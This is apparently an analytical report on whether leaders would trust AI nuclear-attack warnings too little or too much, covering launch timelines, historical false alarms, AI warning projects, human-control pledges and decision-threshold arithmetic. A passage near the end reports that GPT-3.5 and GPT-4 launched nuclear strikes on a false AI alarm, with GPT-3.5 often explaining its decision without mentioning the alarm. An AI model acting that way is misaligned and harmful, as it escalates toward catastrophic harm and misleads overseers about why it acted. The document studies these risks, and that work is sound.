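Careful checking could lead people to disbelieve true warnings. Tao's imaginary AI used the same 25 indicators as the participants, so a person who found them reassuring had good reason to overrule it. A real system might draw on thousands of signals and detect an attack that the few indicators on a person's screen did not reveal. Someone who had learned to trust only what they could verify would then dismiss a true warning when the AI was most useful. Testing this would require crises in which the indicators look reassuring before a real attack, a comparison group that receives human advice, and both participants who have seen their adviser fail and participants who have not.

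## How a nuclear warning reaches a leader and where AI enters

The participants in Tao's experiment read the warning indicators themselves and saw the AI's assessment on a screen. An American president would probably hear of a suspected nuclear attack by telephone, from officers who had already decided what the sensors had detected and how confident to be.

### The American sequence

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed what would happen in that half hour in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). His times are approximate and unofficial. In the table, NORAD is the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and Strategic Command is the American command in charge of nuclear forces.

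| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| **1** | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor |
| **4** | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| **4–9** | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| **9–10** | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
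| **10–15** | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| **10–17** | The president deliberates |
| **17–22** | The president gives an order, and launch crews receive and authenticate it |
| **22–27** | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| **27–30** | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president alone can order a launch. According to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

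The system uses both satellites and radars because they detect different things. A satellite picks up the heat of a burning motor, and a radar tracks a solid object. A large fire might cause a false satellite warning, but a radar would not show it as an object crossing the sky. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the American senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check fundamental to the design. But it takes time, because the radars cannot detect long-range missiles until several minutes into their flight. In Blair's reconstruction, the president's briefing starts before the radars have confirmed anything.

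Officers evaluate doubtful readings in conferences of increasing seniority. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they called 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, or about eight a month, and thousands more about routine events. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officers called only four in that period. One came in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a submarine exercise and one of them seemed to be on an unusual course. The highest level, a missile attack conference, includes the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote that nobody had ever convened one.

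### Launch under attack

The hurry comes mainly from the option to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after a warning of incoming missiles but before they land. Russia knows where the American silos are, so missiles that stay in them might not survive. Launch under attack became part of the war plan and of official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The plan does not oblige the president to use this option.

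Submarine launches are less urgent. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded. Submarines hidden at sea are a second-strike force, meaning they can survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a president who waits for proof can still respond.

### Russian and Chinese practice

Russia also has warning satellites and radars, but much less is public about how a warning would reach its president. The best-known part of the Soviet system is Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a system that monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. Because the country could retaliate even if its leaders were dead, they had less reason to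 act on a doubtful warning, although Perimeter might seem to make accidental war more likely.

China has published even less. For decades it relied on retaliating after an attack. The U.S. Defense Department reports that China is now building warning satellites and radars so that it can launch before enemy missiles land. This would put Chinese leaders under the same time pressure as American ones.

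### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to a headline from the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The screens had shown a simulated attack that had somehow got into the live computer. The group blames a technician who loaded a training tape, but UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be replicated.

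At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared but soon showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Within minutes, Hart and Goldwater report, every command post had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages had been replacing zeros with twos at random. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

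One of these alarms convinced Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that the United States had to hit back. According to an account reproduced in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), he was told in the middle of the night that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. A minute before he meant to call Carter, his assistant telephoned to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979. The hour fits June 1980 better, as does the figure of 2,200, which is the kind of number the faulty chip produced. But the account blames exercise tapes, which points to 1979.

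In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was probably false. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew the system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he was sure nothing had happened.

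On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects him to his commanders, for the first time. By most accounts the alarm lasted only a few minutes, until the rocket's track showed that it was not heading for Russia.

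### What the alarms show about doubt

The people who doubted these alarms were right every time. Most had good evidence, since the radars and satellites contradicted the screens in 1979 and 1980, and the rocket's path contradicted the warning in 1995. Petrov had less evidence. His argument about the five missiles depended on a theory of how the Americans would attack, and such theories had misled Stalin and the Israeli analysts. A small launch can be the start of a larger attack. The physicist Theodore Postol explains in slides (2022) that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could block radar in that part of the sky for tens of minutes, and that an attacker could use one to hide incoming missiles. A radar's failure to detect missiles would then be poor evidence that the satellite was wrong.

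The alarms don't show whether the same people would have believed a true warning, because the system has never faced a nuclear attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have as good a record as Petrov. The sensors are better tested than the people, since satellites regularly detect real missiles in exercises and conventional wars. Nobody knows how a warning centre would respond to hundreds of missiles aimed at its own country.

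Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who handled the false warning of June 1980, but asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed erroneous data. They described "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the warning was false. Anyone still looking for a broken chip might well have taken the first warning of real missiles for another error.

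Strategic Air Command had started its bombers' engines at the first sign of attack, which was reasonable because it did little harm and could save the aircraft. After June 1980, its officers under most conditions had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before starting the engines. The change prevents needless alerts but delays the crews if the attack is real.

### AI in operation and in development

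Computers have processed missile warnings for decades, and much of the technology now in service is automated but is not AI in the modern sense. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the results. The software that handles data from warning satellites has recently improved, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* calls the new version "more automated". No government appears to have confirmed that it uses AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

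The best-documented AI project is a filter for false missile tracks. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff tracked more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter uses features such as speed and altitude to distinguish real tracks from false ones. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real ones. The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by early 2025 but does not seem to have announced doing so.

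Removing 80 per cent of the false tracks would still leave about 240 for every real event. It is also unclear how often the filter would discard a real missile. If the trial had the same mixture of tracks as ordinary operations, it included only about 83 real events. Losing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a loss rate of up to about 4 per cent. Operators would never see a discarded warning, so the result would be an error of omission.

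The Pentagon is also seeking AI that can merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores, and display them within five seconds. The Defense Innovation Unit's request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. It covers space and missile threats in general and does not single out nuclear warning. The alerts could go to analysts or directly to automated systems, as Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) also notes.

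Such fusion could find an attack that no single sensor reveals. But it could also weaken the cross-check between satellites and radars if the same software processes both sets of data. In June 1980 the officers exposed the faulty chip by checking displays that did not depend on it, and a single combined score would have made that harder. The request calls for transparent reasoning and a record of the data's sources, which would help if an officer had time to read them.

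### What AI might do next

Agahi also describes proposals for AI that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice when a sensor is malfunctioning. In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster classification and prediction of flight paths would give a president more time. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there is no data from a nuclear war on which to train such a system. He feared that it would perform well in peacetime, earn people's trust, and then fail in a crisis.

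Mineiro has the better argument about classifying individual launches, because engineers have plenty of real missiles to learn from. Scharre's objection is much stronger against AI that estimates what an adversary intends, because those estimates depend on politics and on events that have never happened. Messmer adds that a system trained on other crises could miss signals in a nuclear one as well as misread them, and so fail to detect an attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article from June 2026, argues that the American military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict launches. Such a prediction reaches a leader earlier than a satellite warning would, but radar cannot confirm it.

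AI could also summarise information for leaders or suggest responses. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage", but he was describing its general potential.

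Experts disagree about how fast militaries are adding AI to nuclear command systems. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to do so. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyber attack. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

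Both views could be right, because AI in ordinary intelligence work can affect nuclear decisions too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the greatest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", more than from direct authority over weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). A president who has read AI-assisted intelligence for weeks before an alarm will already have a view of how likely an attack is, and that view affects how much any warning should change his mind.

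### Commitments to human control

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In their accounts of Xi's September 2026 meeting with President Trump, China said that AI must stay under human control, while the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification.

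On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, the United Nations reports. This goes further than the other commitments, because the American command system includes missile warning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

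A promise that a person will decide on nuclear use still lets governments use AI to prepare almost everything that person learns before deciding. It also doesn't ensure that the person judges well. A human was in the loop both when Brzezinski believed a false alarm and when Petrov dismissed one.

### The people between an AI and a president

Like any other warning, an AI's judgement would normally pass through several people before it reached the president, and any of them could doubt it. The warning team at NORAD, for example, could look for a matching radar track, find none yet, and report no confidence. The president might never learn that AI was involved. He would hear a general say "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and he might judge that report more by his opinion of the general than by his opinion of AI. Experiments on trust in algorithms may therefore apply more to warning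 officers than to presidents.

Disbelief early in the sequence would also leave less time for everyone later. Suppose AI correctly identifies an attack from satellite data, but the warning team reports no confidence at four minutes and changes its mind only when radars detect the missiles at 10 to 15 minutes. If notifying and briefing the president still takes about six minutes, he starts to deliberate at 16 to 21 minutes instead of at 10. In Blair's timeline, he has to decide by about 17 minutes for the land-based missiles to leave their silos in time. Even if he believed the warning immediately, he would have to decide almost at once or give up the option of launching under attack.

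## Whether leaders would trust an AI nuclear warning too little or too much

Most of the debate about AI in nuclear warning concerns leaders who believe a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues give two reasons why writers on military AI worry more about excessive trust than about disbelief, though neither shows that disbelief is less dangerous. AI often fails by producing plausible but false output instead of breaking down visibly, and people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are equally bad.

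The case that aversion is the larger risk has three premises:

1. Leaders will receive nuclear warnings that depend on AI.
2. They will dismiss true warnings more often than they believe false ones.
3. Dismissing a true warning will do more harm than believing a false one.

The argument that overtrust is the larger risk shares the first premise and reverses the other two. Tao leans towards this view, as does *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper which argues that AI support may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz expects too much trust at first and too little later. Nobody seems to have defended all three premises about aversion together, although Kahn and colleagues say that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

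### Whether leaders will receive such warnings

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence analyst Singer (2026) doubts that AI will have much influence on nuclear decisions. He argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to follow a machine that contradicts it. Militaries want AI for finding and striking moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

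These are good reasons to doubt that a president will ask an AI whether to launch, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI will contribute to warnings. Singer says militaries need AI to find a needle in a moving haystack, and picking out a real attack from thousands of harmless sensor readings is that kind of problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, says AI already helps to monitor airspace and track threats, though this is much less than judging whether a nuclear attack is under way.

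Horowitz predicts that a government confident in its second-strike force will have little reason to take risks with AI, while one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Autocrats who distrust their own officers might also like a system that puts fewer people between themselves and a launch. Horowitz says there is not yet evidence to test these predictions.

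The first premise is therefore likely true in a weak form, in which AI has processed some of the data behind a warning, whether or not leaders know it.

### Which mistake would be more common

"More often" can refer to the rate of mistakes or to their number. Suppose that over several decades 20 false alarms reach a country's leaders, and there is a 10 per cent chance of one real attack. Suppose also that the leaders believe 2 per cent of false alarms and dismiss 50 per cent of true warnings, so they are 25 times as likely to misjudge a true warning as a false one. The expected number of believed false alarms is 0.4, compared with 0.05 for dismissed true warnings, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. The second premise could therefore be true of the rate of mistakes but not of their number.

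The evidence is mixed on whether leaders would more often disbelieve true AI warnings or trust false ones. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research on high stakes that points towards disbelief, but their own aircraft task did not test the effect of stakes. Tao found that people put too much trust in an AI with a clean record, but the final test included no true warning, so it cannot show which mistake is more common.

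Tao also gives reasons why real leaders might behave differently from the participants. Leaders might think harder because more is at stake, be more sceptical of AI, or be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, and a real system would be harder to check. Both sets of arguments are reasonable, and nobody has measured how strong each effect would be.

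Singer's argument about self-confident leaders also implies, though he does not say so, that a president too sure of himself to follow a machine's false alarm may ignore its true warning for the same reason. Singer cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". This survey is weak evidence of how people would behave, since people in Skitka's experiment relied on an aid they underrated.

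A workshop described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) suggests that the same people could trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others went through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third added automated prompts that flagged where bias might enter a decision. Participants said they welcomed AI output that matched what they already thought and tended to set aside output that did not. The workshop collected participants' reflections and did not measure how often either mistake occurred. Some of the reflections were about how participants imagined real leaders would behave.

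If trust is selective in this way, the likely mistake depends on when the warning comes. Leaders are inclined to dismiss an alarm in calm times, because it contradicts what they expect, and to believe one in a crisis, because it confirms their fears. A false alarm would therefore be most persuasive during a crisis. Most true warnings would probably come then too, so disbelief would mainly be a danger if an enemy attacked without a crisis.

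A crisis justifies believing an alarm more readily, because it raises the prior odds of an attack. Leaders would be wrong to count the crisis again as a reason to think that the AI is more reliable than usual.

### What could move leaders towards belief or disbelief

Horowitz describes three stages in the life of a technology. People first trust it too much, then go through a "trust gap" in which they trust it too little, and finally learn how good it is. His example is Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even after better breech-loaders and repeaters were available. He accepts that the model is notional and that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the early hype. For nuclear warning, the last stage may be especially hard to reach because officers have no real attacks to learn from.

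A well-known AI failure could make people more likely to disbelieve later warnings. Horowitz warns that early accidents may turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology. After one false alarm, the AI no longer swayed Tao's participants, but they had experienced the failure themselves a few minutes earlier. Whether a president would react the same way after reading about a failure is conjecture.

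A long clean record would probably increase trust, and research on automation in other fields supports this. Operators might have years of good experience with a warning system, whereas Tao's participants had four rounds. But a system that had never raised a false alarm might have a high threshold for issuing a warning, in which case operators could infer little from its record about how many attacks it would miss.

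A leader's beliefs about the adversary could lead to too little trust in a warning or too much. Stalin's theory about Hitler made him reject true warnings, while a leader convinced that an enemy is about to strike would be more likely to accept a false one. Plenty of historical evidence shows that such beliefs affect how leaders treat warnings from people, but the evidence about warnings from AI comes mostly from the workshop.

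Advisers may affect a leader's trust in a warning more than any of these factors. Workshop participants said that groups tended to follow whoever spoke with confidence, and that people found it hard to reopen a question once the group had tentatively agreed. Singer adds that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. A general's endorsement could therefore overcome a president's doubts about AI, whether the warning was true or false. No experiment has tested this with real heads of government.

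Asking a second AI could be a poor substitute for an independent adviser. Tao ran the same crisis test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the final crisis. With a false alarm from an AI that had been reliable until then, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by citing the alarming indicators and did not mention the AI assessment. An officer who read such an explanation could mistake a repeated false alarm for independent confirmation. Both models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

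### How the costs depend on the force

A country with a secure second-strike force loses little by waiting, because it can still retaliate if the attack is real. If the warning is false, waiting avoids starting a nuclear war. A country whose weapons or leaders might not survive a first strike risks more by waiting, because it may be unable to retaliate.

The table applies the threshold formula to invented losses. The loss from acting on a false alarm is 1,000 units for a launch, 5 for dispersing forces and 1 for sheltering leaders.

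| Decision | Loss from waiting, secure force | Threshold, secure force | Loss from waiting, vulnerable force | Threshold, vulnerable force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Launching** | 10 | 99% | 500 | 67% |
| **Dispersing forces** | 5 | 50% | 45 | 10% |
| **Sheltering leaders** | 19 | 5% | 99 | 1% |

Suppose the evidence justifies a 90 per cent belief that an attack is under way, but the leader distrusts the AI and puts the probability at 50 per cent. With a secure force, this doesn't change the launch decision, because both figures are below the 99 per cent threshold. With a vulnerable force, the leader should launch on these figures but doesn't. Waiting has an expected loss of 450 and launching one of 100, so the disbelief raises the expected loss by 350.

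Vulnerability also makes overtrust more dangerous. Suppose the evidence justifies only 20 per cent confidence in a warning, but a credulous leader has 80 per cent. That leader would still wait if the country's nuclear force were secure, but would launch if it were vulnerable. The expected loss from launching is 800, against 100 from waiting, so overtrust adds 700 to the expected loss. If Horowitz is right that insecure states are the most tempted by AI, the countries that adopt it most eagerly may also be the ones where trusting it too little or too much does the most harm.

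The 500 units are the most doubtful figure in the table. Once missiles are in flight, retaliation cannot save the cities they are aimed at. It might destroy weapons that the enemy has held back, or persuade the enemy to stop. The threat of retaliation can deter an attack, but carrying it out cannot deter one already under way. Someone who values retaliation at only 100 units would have a launch threshold of 91 per cent even with a vulnerable force. A leader who thinks an attacker must not go unpunished would set a lower threshold.

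Tao's participants were willing to strike once they put the chance of an attack at about 61 per cent, far below the 99 per cent threshold in the table, even though the United States has a secure force. The comparison is not exact, because they were considering a pre-emptive strike, which might save cities by destroying North Korean missiles before launch. Still, part of the danger in the experiment came from participants' willingness to start a nuclear war when there was about a 39 per cent chance that no attack was coming, and better judgement about AI would not have removed that willingness.

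AI could also change the consequences of believing or doubting a warning without producing the warning itself. Horowitz considers whether drones, sensors and pattern recognition will let one country track another's mobile launchers and submarines. This could make a secure force seem vulnerable and its owner more willing to launch. He doubts such tracking will be possible soon, because an attacker would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and submarines are hard to follow underwater. Singer worries that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which get close to a target before sensors detect them, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. A leader with a secure force could still wait for the first explosions, but one who expected to be killed might not.

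### Precautions and calls

Disbelief is often the worse error when leaders are deciding whether to take precautions, although overtrust is more dangerous when a country with a secure force is deciding whether to launch. Suppose again that the evidence justifies a 20 per cent belief in an attack, and a distrustful leader puts it at 3 per cent. If the country's force is secure, that leader would not take shelter even though it was worth doing. The leader of a country with a vulnerable force would take shelter but leave the forces where they were.

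Dispersing forces is risky. Tao describes how an adversary might see an unexplained alert as hostile and respond with its own alert, which would seem to confirm the AI's original warning. The 5 units in the table could represent a 1 in 200 chance that dispersal starts a war with a loss of 1,000 units. In a tense crisis the chance might be much higher, and measures that the other side cannot see, such as moving a vice-president to a bunker, would then be better.

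Early precautions can also make a later launch less tempting. If dispersing a vulnerable force cuts the expected loss of waiting out a real attack from 500 units to 50, the launch threshold rises from 67 to about 95 per cent. A leader who dismisses the first warning and leaves the force exposed may therefore be more tempted to launch hastily when a second one arrives.

The threshold formula fits a call to the adversary less well, because a call can be most useful when the warning is false. The other side may be able to explain a rocket test or an exercise. If a real launch was accidental or unauthorised, it might say so and help to limit the response. If the attack is deliberate, the call will probably achieve little, but it takes only a few minutes. Messmer points out that if AI gives an earlier warning, leaders can use the extra time to de-escalate. A leader who waits for older sensors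 to confirm the warning before calling loses some of that time.

A leader who trusts the AI too readily might not call the adversary either, if he assumes the adversary would lie. Workshop participants expected conciliatory signals to be deceptive even before the simulation began, and cited the Russian tradition of military deception.

### The disbelieved "all clear"

Distrust of an AI favours escalation when the AI reports that an alarm is false, for example because a supposed missile's heat does not match that of any known rocket. Horowitz similarly argues that faster processing could give leaders time to expose a false warning, but that people in a trust gap may miss the error because they do not believe the system that found it.

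Suppose a satellite alarm convinces a leader with a vulnerable force that the chance of an attack is 70 per cent, just above the 67 per cent launch threshold. An AI then gives an all clear, which it is ten times as likely to do when there is no attack as when there is one. The leader's estimate should fall to about 19 per cent. If he distrusts the AI and treats its all clear as only 1.1 times as likely when there is no attack, his estimate falls only to 68 per cent and he still launches.

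Workshop participants thought that leaders would worry more about missing a real threat than about overreacting to a false one, and would fear looking hesitant. That would make them quick to accept alarms and slow to accept reassurance. But research on blame cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, so a leader might find it easier to wait. It is unknown which tendency would be stronger in someone deciding whether to launch. The captain of the *Vincennes* did not act on a true reassurance, but it came from an officer, not an algorithm.

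Experiments have not shown whether people would trust a correct reassurance from an AI as much as one from a person. The aircraft task included advice that an aircraft was friendly, but Kahn and colleagues combined it with advice that an aircraft was hostile when they compared cadets and civilians. A useful test would show participants an alarming display and then give them the same correct reassurance from either a person or an AI.

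Trusting every all clear would not solve the problem. An enemy preparing an attack would have a strong motive to hack the system or feed it false data so that it reported nothing. An AI trained on the same faulty data as the original alarm would also be a poor check on it. Pogrebna and Paul warn that a confident AI estimate of a low risk of war could tempt leaders to take bolder steps, which could then help cause a crisis.

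Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might be a useful hedge when an AI reports a missile attack. This is sensible advice for a leader deciding whether to launch, but applying the same suspicion to an all clear would make the leader more likely to act on a false alarm.

### Warnings of an attack days away

Some nuclear warnings would come before any missiles were launched. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have only minutes if they intend to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. An AI might detect that an adversary was moving warheads out of storage, sending submarines to sea and evacuating officials, and estimate that an attack was likely within a week.

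An AI forecast of a nuclear attack would resemble the warnings before Barbarossa or the Yom Kippur War much more than it would resemble a missile alert. The military movements behind the forecast could also mean an exercise, a bluff or a precaution, and radar could not show which. Leaders would have time to consult their theories about the adversary, ask for another study and wait for a predicted date to pass. Disbelief therefore seems more likely than with a missile alert, though this is an inference from warnings given by people. No leader is publicly known to have rejected a correct AI forecast of a nuclear attack.

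Tao's experiment also concerned a possible future launch, but participants had less than two minutes for each decision. We may learn little from their overtrust about leaders who had a week to seek more evidence.

Doubt might also be justified. If Scharre is right that AI would fail in a nuclear crisis, a leader who gives its forecast little weight is not showing algorithm aversion. Human analysts have no experience of nuclear war either, but Scharre argues in Breaking Defense (2025) that people adapt better to new situations.

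Extra time makes it easier to respond without believing the forecast. A government that gives the forecast a 10 per cent chance of being right can check its shelters, move some forces quietly and ask the adversary what it is doing. If the adversary is planning an attack, asking also shows that it has lost the element of surprise, which may persuade it to call off the attack. A pre-emptive strike would be a far worse response to a false forecast, because the adversary might have had no intention of attacking and would still have had days to show it.

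## Ways to get true warnings heard without believing more false ones

Cheap precautions limit the harm from disbelief, but it would be better if leaders recognised more true warnings. A government can tell its officials to take warnings more seriously. In signal detection theory, this lowers their threshold, so they will believe more true warnings and more false ones. The government can instead help officials tell true warnings from false ones, which can reduce both kinds of error.

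Suppose a government receives 1,000 warnings, 50 of them true, and believes half of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. The table compares two hypothetical reforms that would each lead the government to believe 80 per cent of the true warnings.

| | True warnings believed (of 50) | False alarms believed (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reform** | 25 | about 48 |
| **Lower threshold** | 40 | about 200 |
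| **Better discrimination** | 40 | about 28 |

An inquiry that counted only real attacks would find the two reforms equally successful. Most evidence on remedies has this weakness because it comes from disasters.

### Precise warnings and receptive leaders

Dahl's main example of a precise warning that reached a receptive leader is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers expected a Japanese attack on a Pacific island base, but naval officers disagreed about the intelligence. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, sided with Joseph Rochefort's team. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) gives much of the credit to a specialist who convinced Nimitz to trust his analysis.

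Nimitz also had an easier decision than most leaders who receive a warning. His country was already at war, Pearl Harbor had been attacked only six months earlier, and he could reverse his preparations. The naval officer Safford (2020), in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, quotes the argument for preparing: if no attack came, "we may look silly but there will be time for our ships to refuel". Midway therefore supports having a low threshold for acting on warnings as well as having precise intelligence.

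Borer, Twining and Burkett are more pessimistic. In a 2013 article, summarised in Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024), they argue that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted. If this is right, even clearer intelligence would have achieved little.

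However, a warning called "unambiguous" after the event may not have seemed so at the time. CIA headquarters did not support its own Saigon station's forecast of the Tet Offensive, so even intelligence officers with no policy to defend could doubt it.

Dahl could accept all three cases, since he argues that success takes receptive leaders as well as precise warning. But his claim is hard to refute if the only evidence that a leader was receptive is that the leader acted. A fair test would measure receptiveness beforehand, for example by checking whether the leader had already asked for plans to deal with that danger.

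### Independent second sources

Suppose a sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. If a government adds two more sensors like it and believes a warning only when at least two of the three agree, it will miss about 3 per cent of attacks instead of 10, and its false alarm rate will fall to about 0.03 per cent. Changing the threshold on the original sensor could not reduce both kinds of error.

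The benefit depends on the sensors making independent mistakes. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a data feed that all three share, the combined false alarm rate will be about 0.12 per cent, four times as high. Adding a second source can also make disbelief worse if both sources must agree. A government that has only two sensors and requires both to agree will have very few false alarms but will miss 19 per cent of attacks.

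People can also share an assumption rather than a data feed. On the night before the Hamas attack of October 2023, Yaron Finkelman, then head of Israel's Southern Command, told other senior officers about both suspicious and reassuring signs from Gaza. According to Israel Hayom (2026), he said that everyone he had spoken to in military intelligence and in Shin Bet, the domestic security service, put the chance of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero.

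Shin Bet's agreement added little. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, write that the agency had collected little noteworthy intelligence on Hamas's plans. According to a Hoover Institution policy brief, both elected and unelected officials had held the same flawed conceptions for years. Before counting a second opinion as confirmation, a leader could ask what single mistake would make both sources wrong; here, that mistake was the belief that Hamas was deterred.

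### Appointed dissenters

In 1974, after the previous year's failure, Israeli military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. According to the magazine Al Majalla, the department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

The head of this department warned about Hamas four times between 21 and 27 September 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent two notes to decision-makers in the army and the government and made his case at two meetings, one of them with the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were building closer ties and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. This account comes from a letter he wrote that December,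 when he had an interest in showing he had been right, but the army can check it against the notes.

He had excellent access to senior people, but it made no difference. Hanauer and Connell note that the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, though they doubt more staff would have changed anyone's mind.

Senior officers had one good reason to discount him. A person whose job is to disagree will probably disagree whether or not an attack is coming, so his dissent alone has a likelihood ratio close to one. Only his evidence could persuade them, and it concerned regional politics, not Hamas's units or routes. V., the Unit 8200 analyst, had far more specific evidence but much less access.

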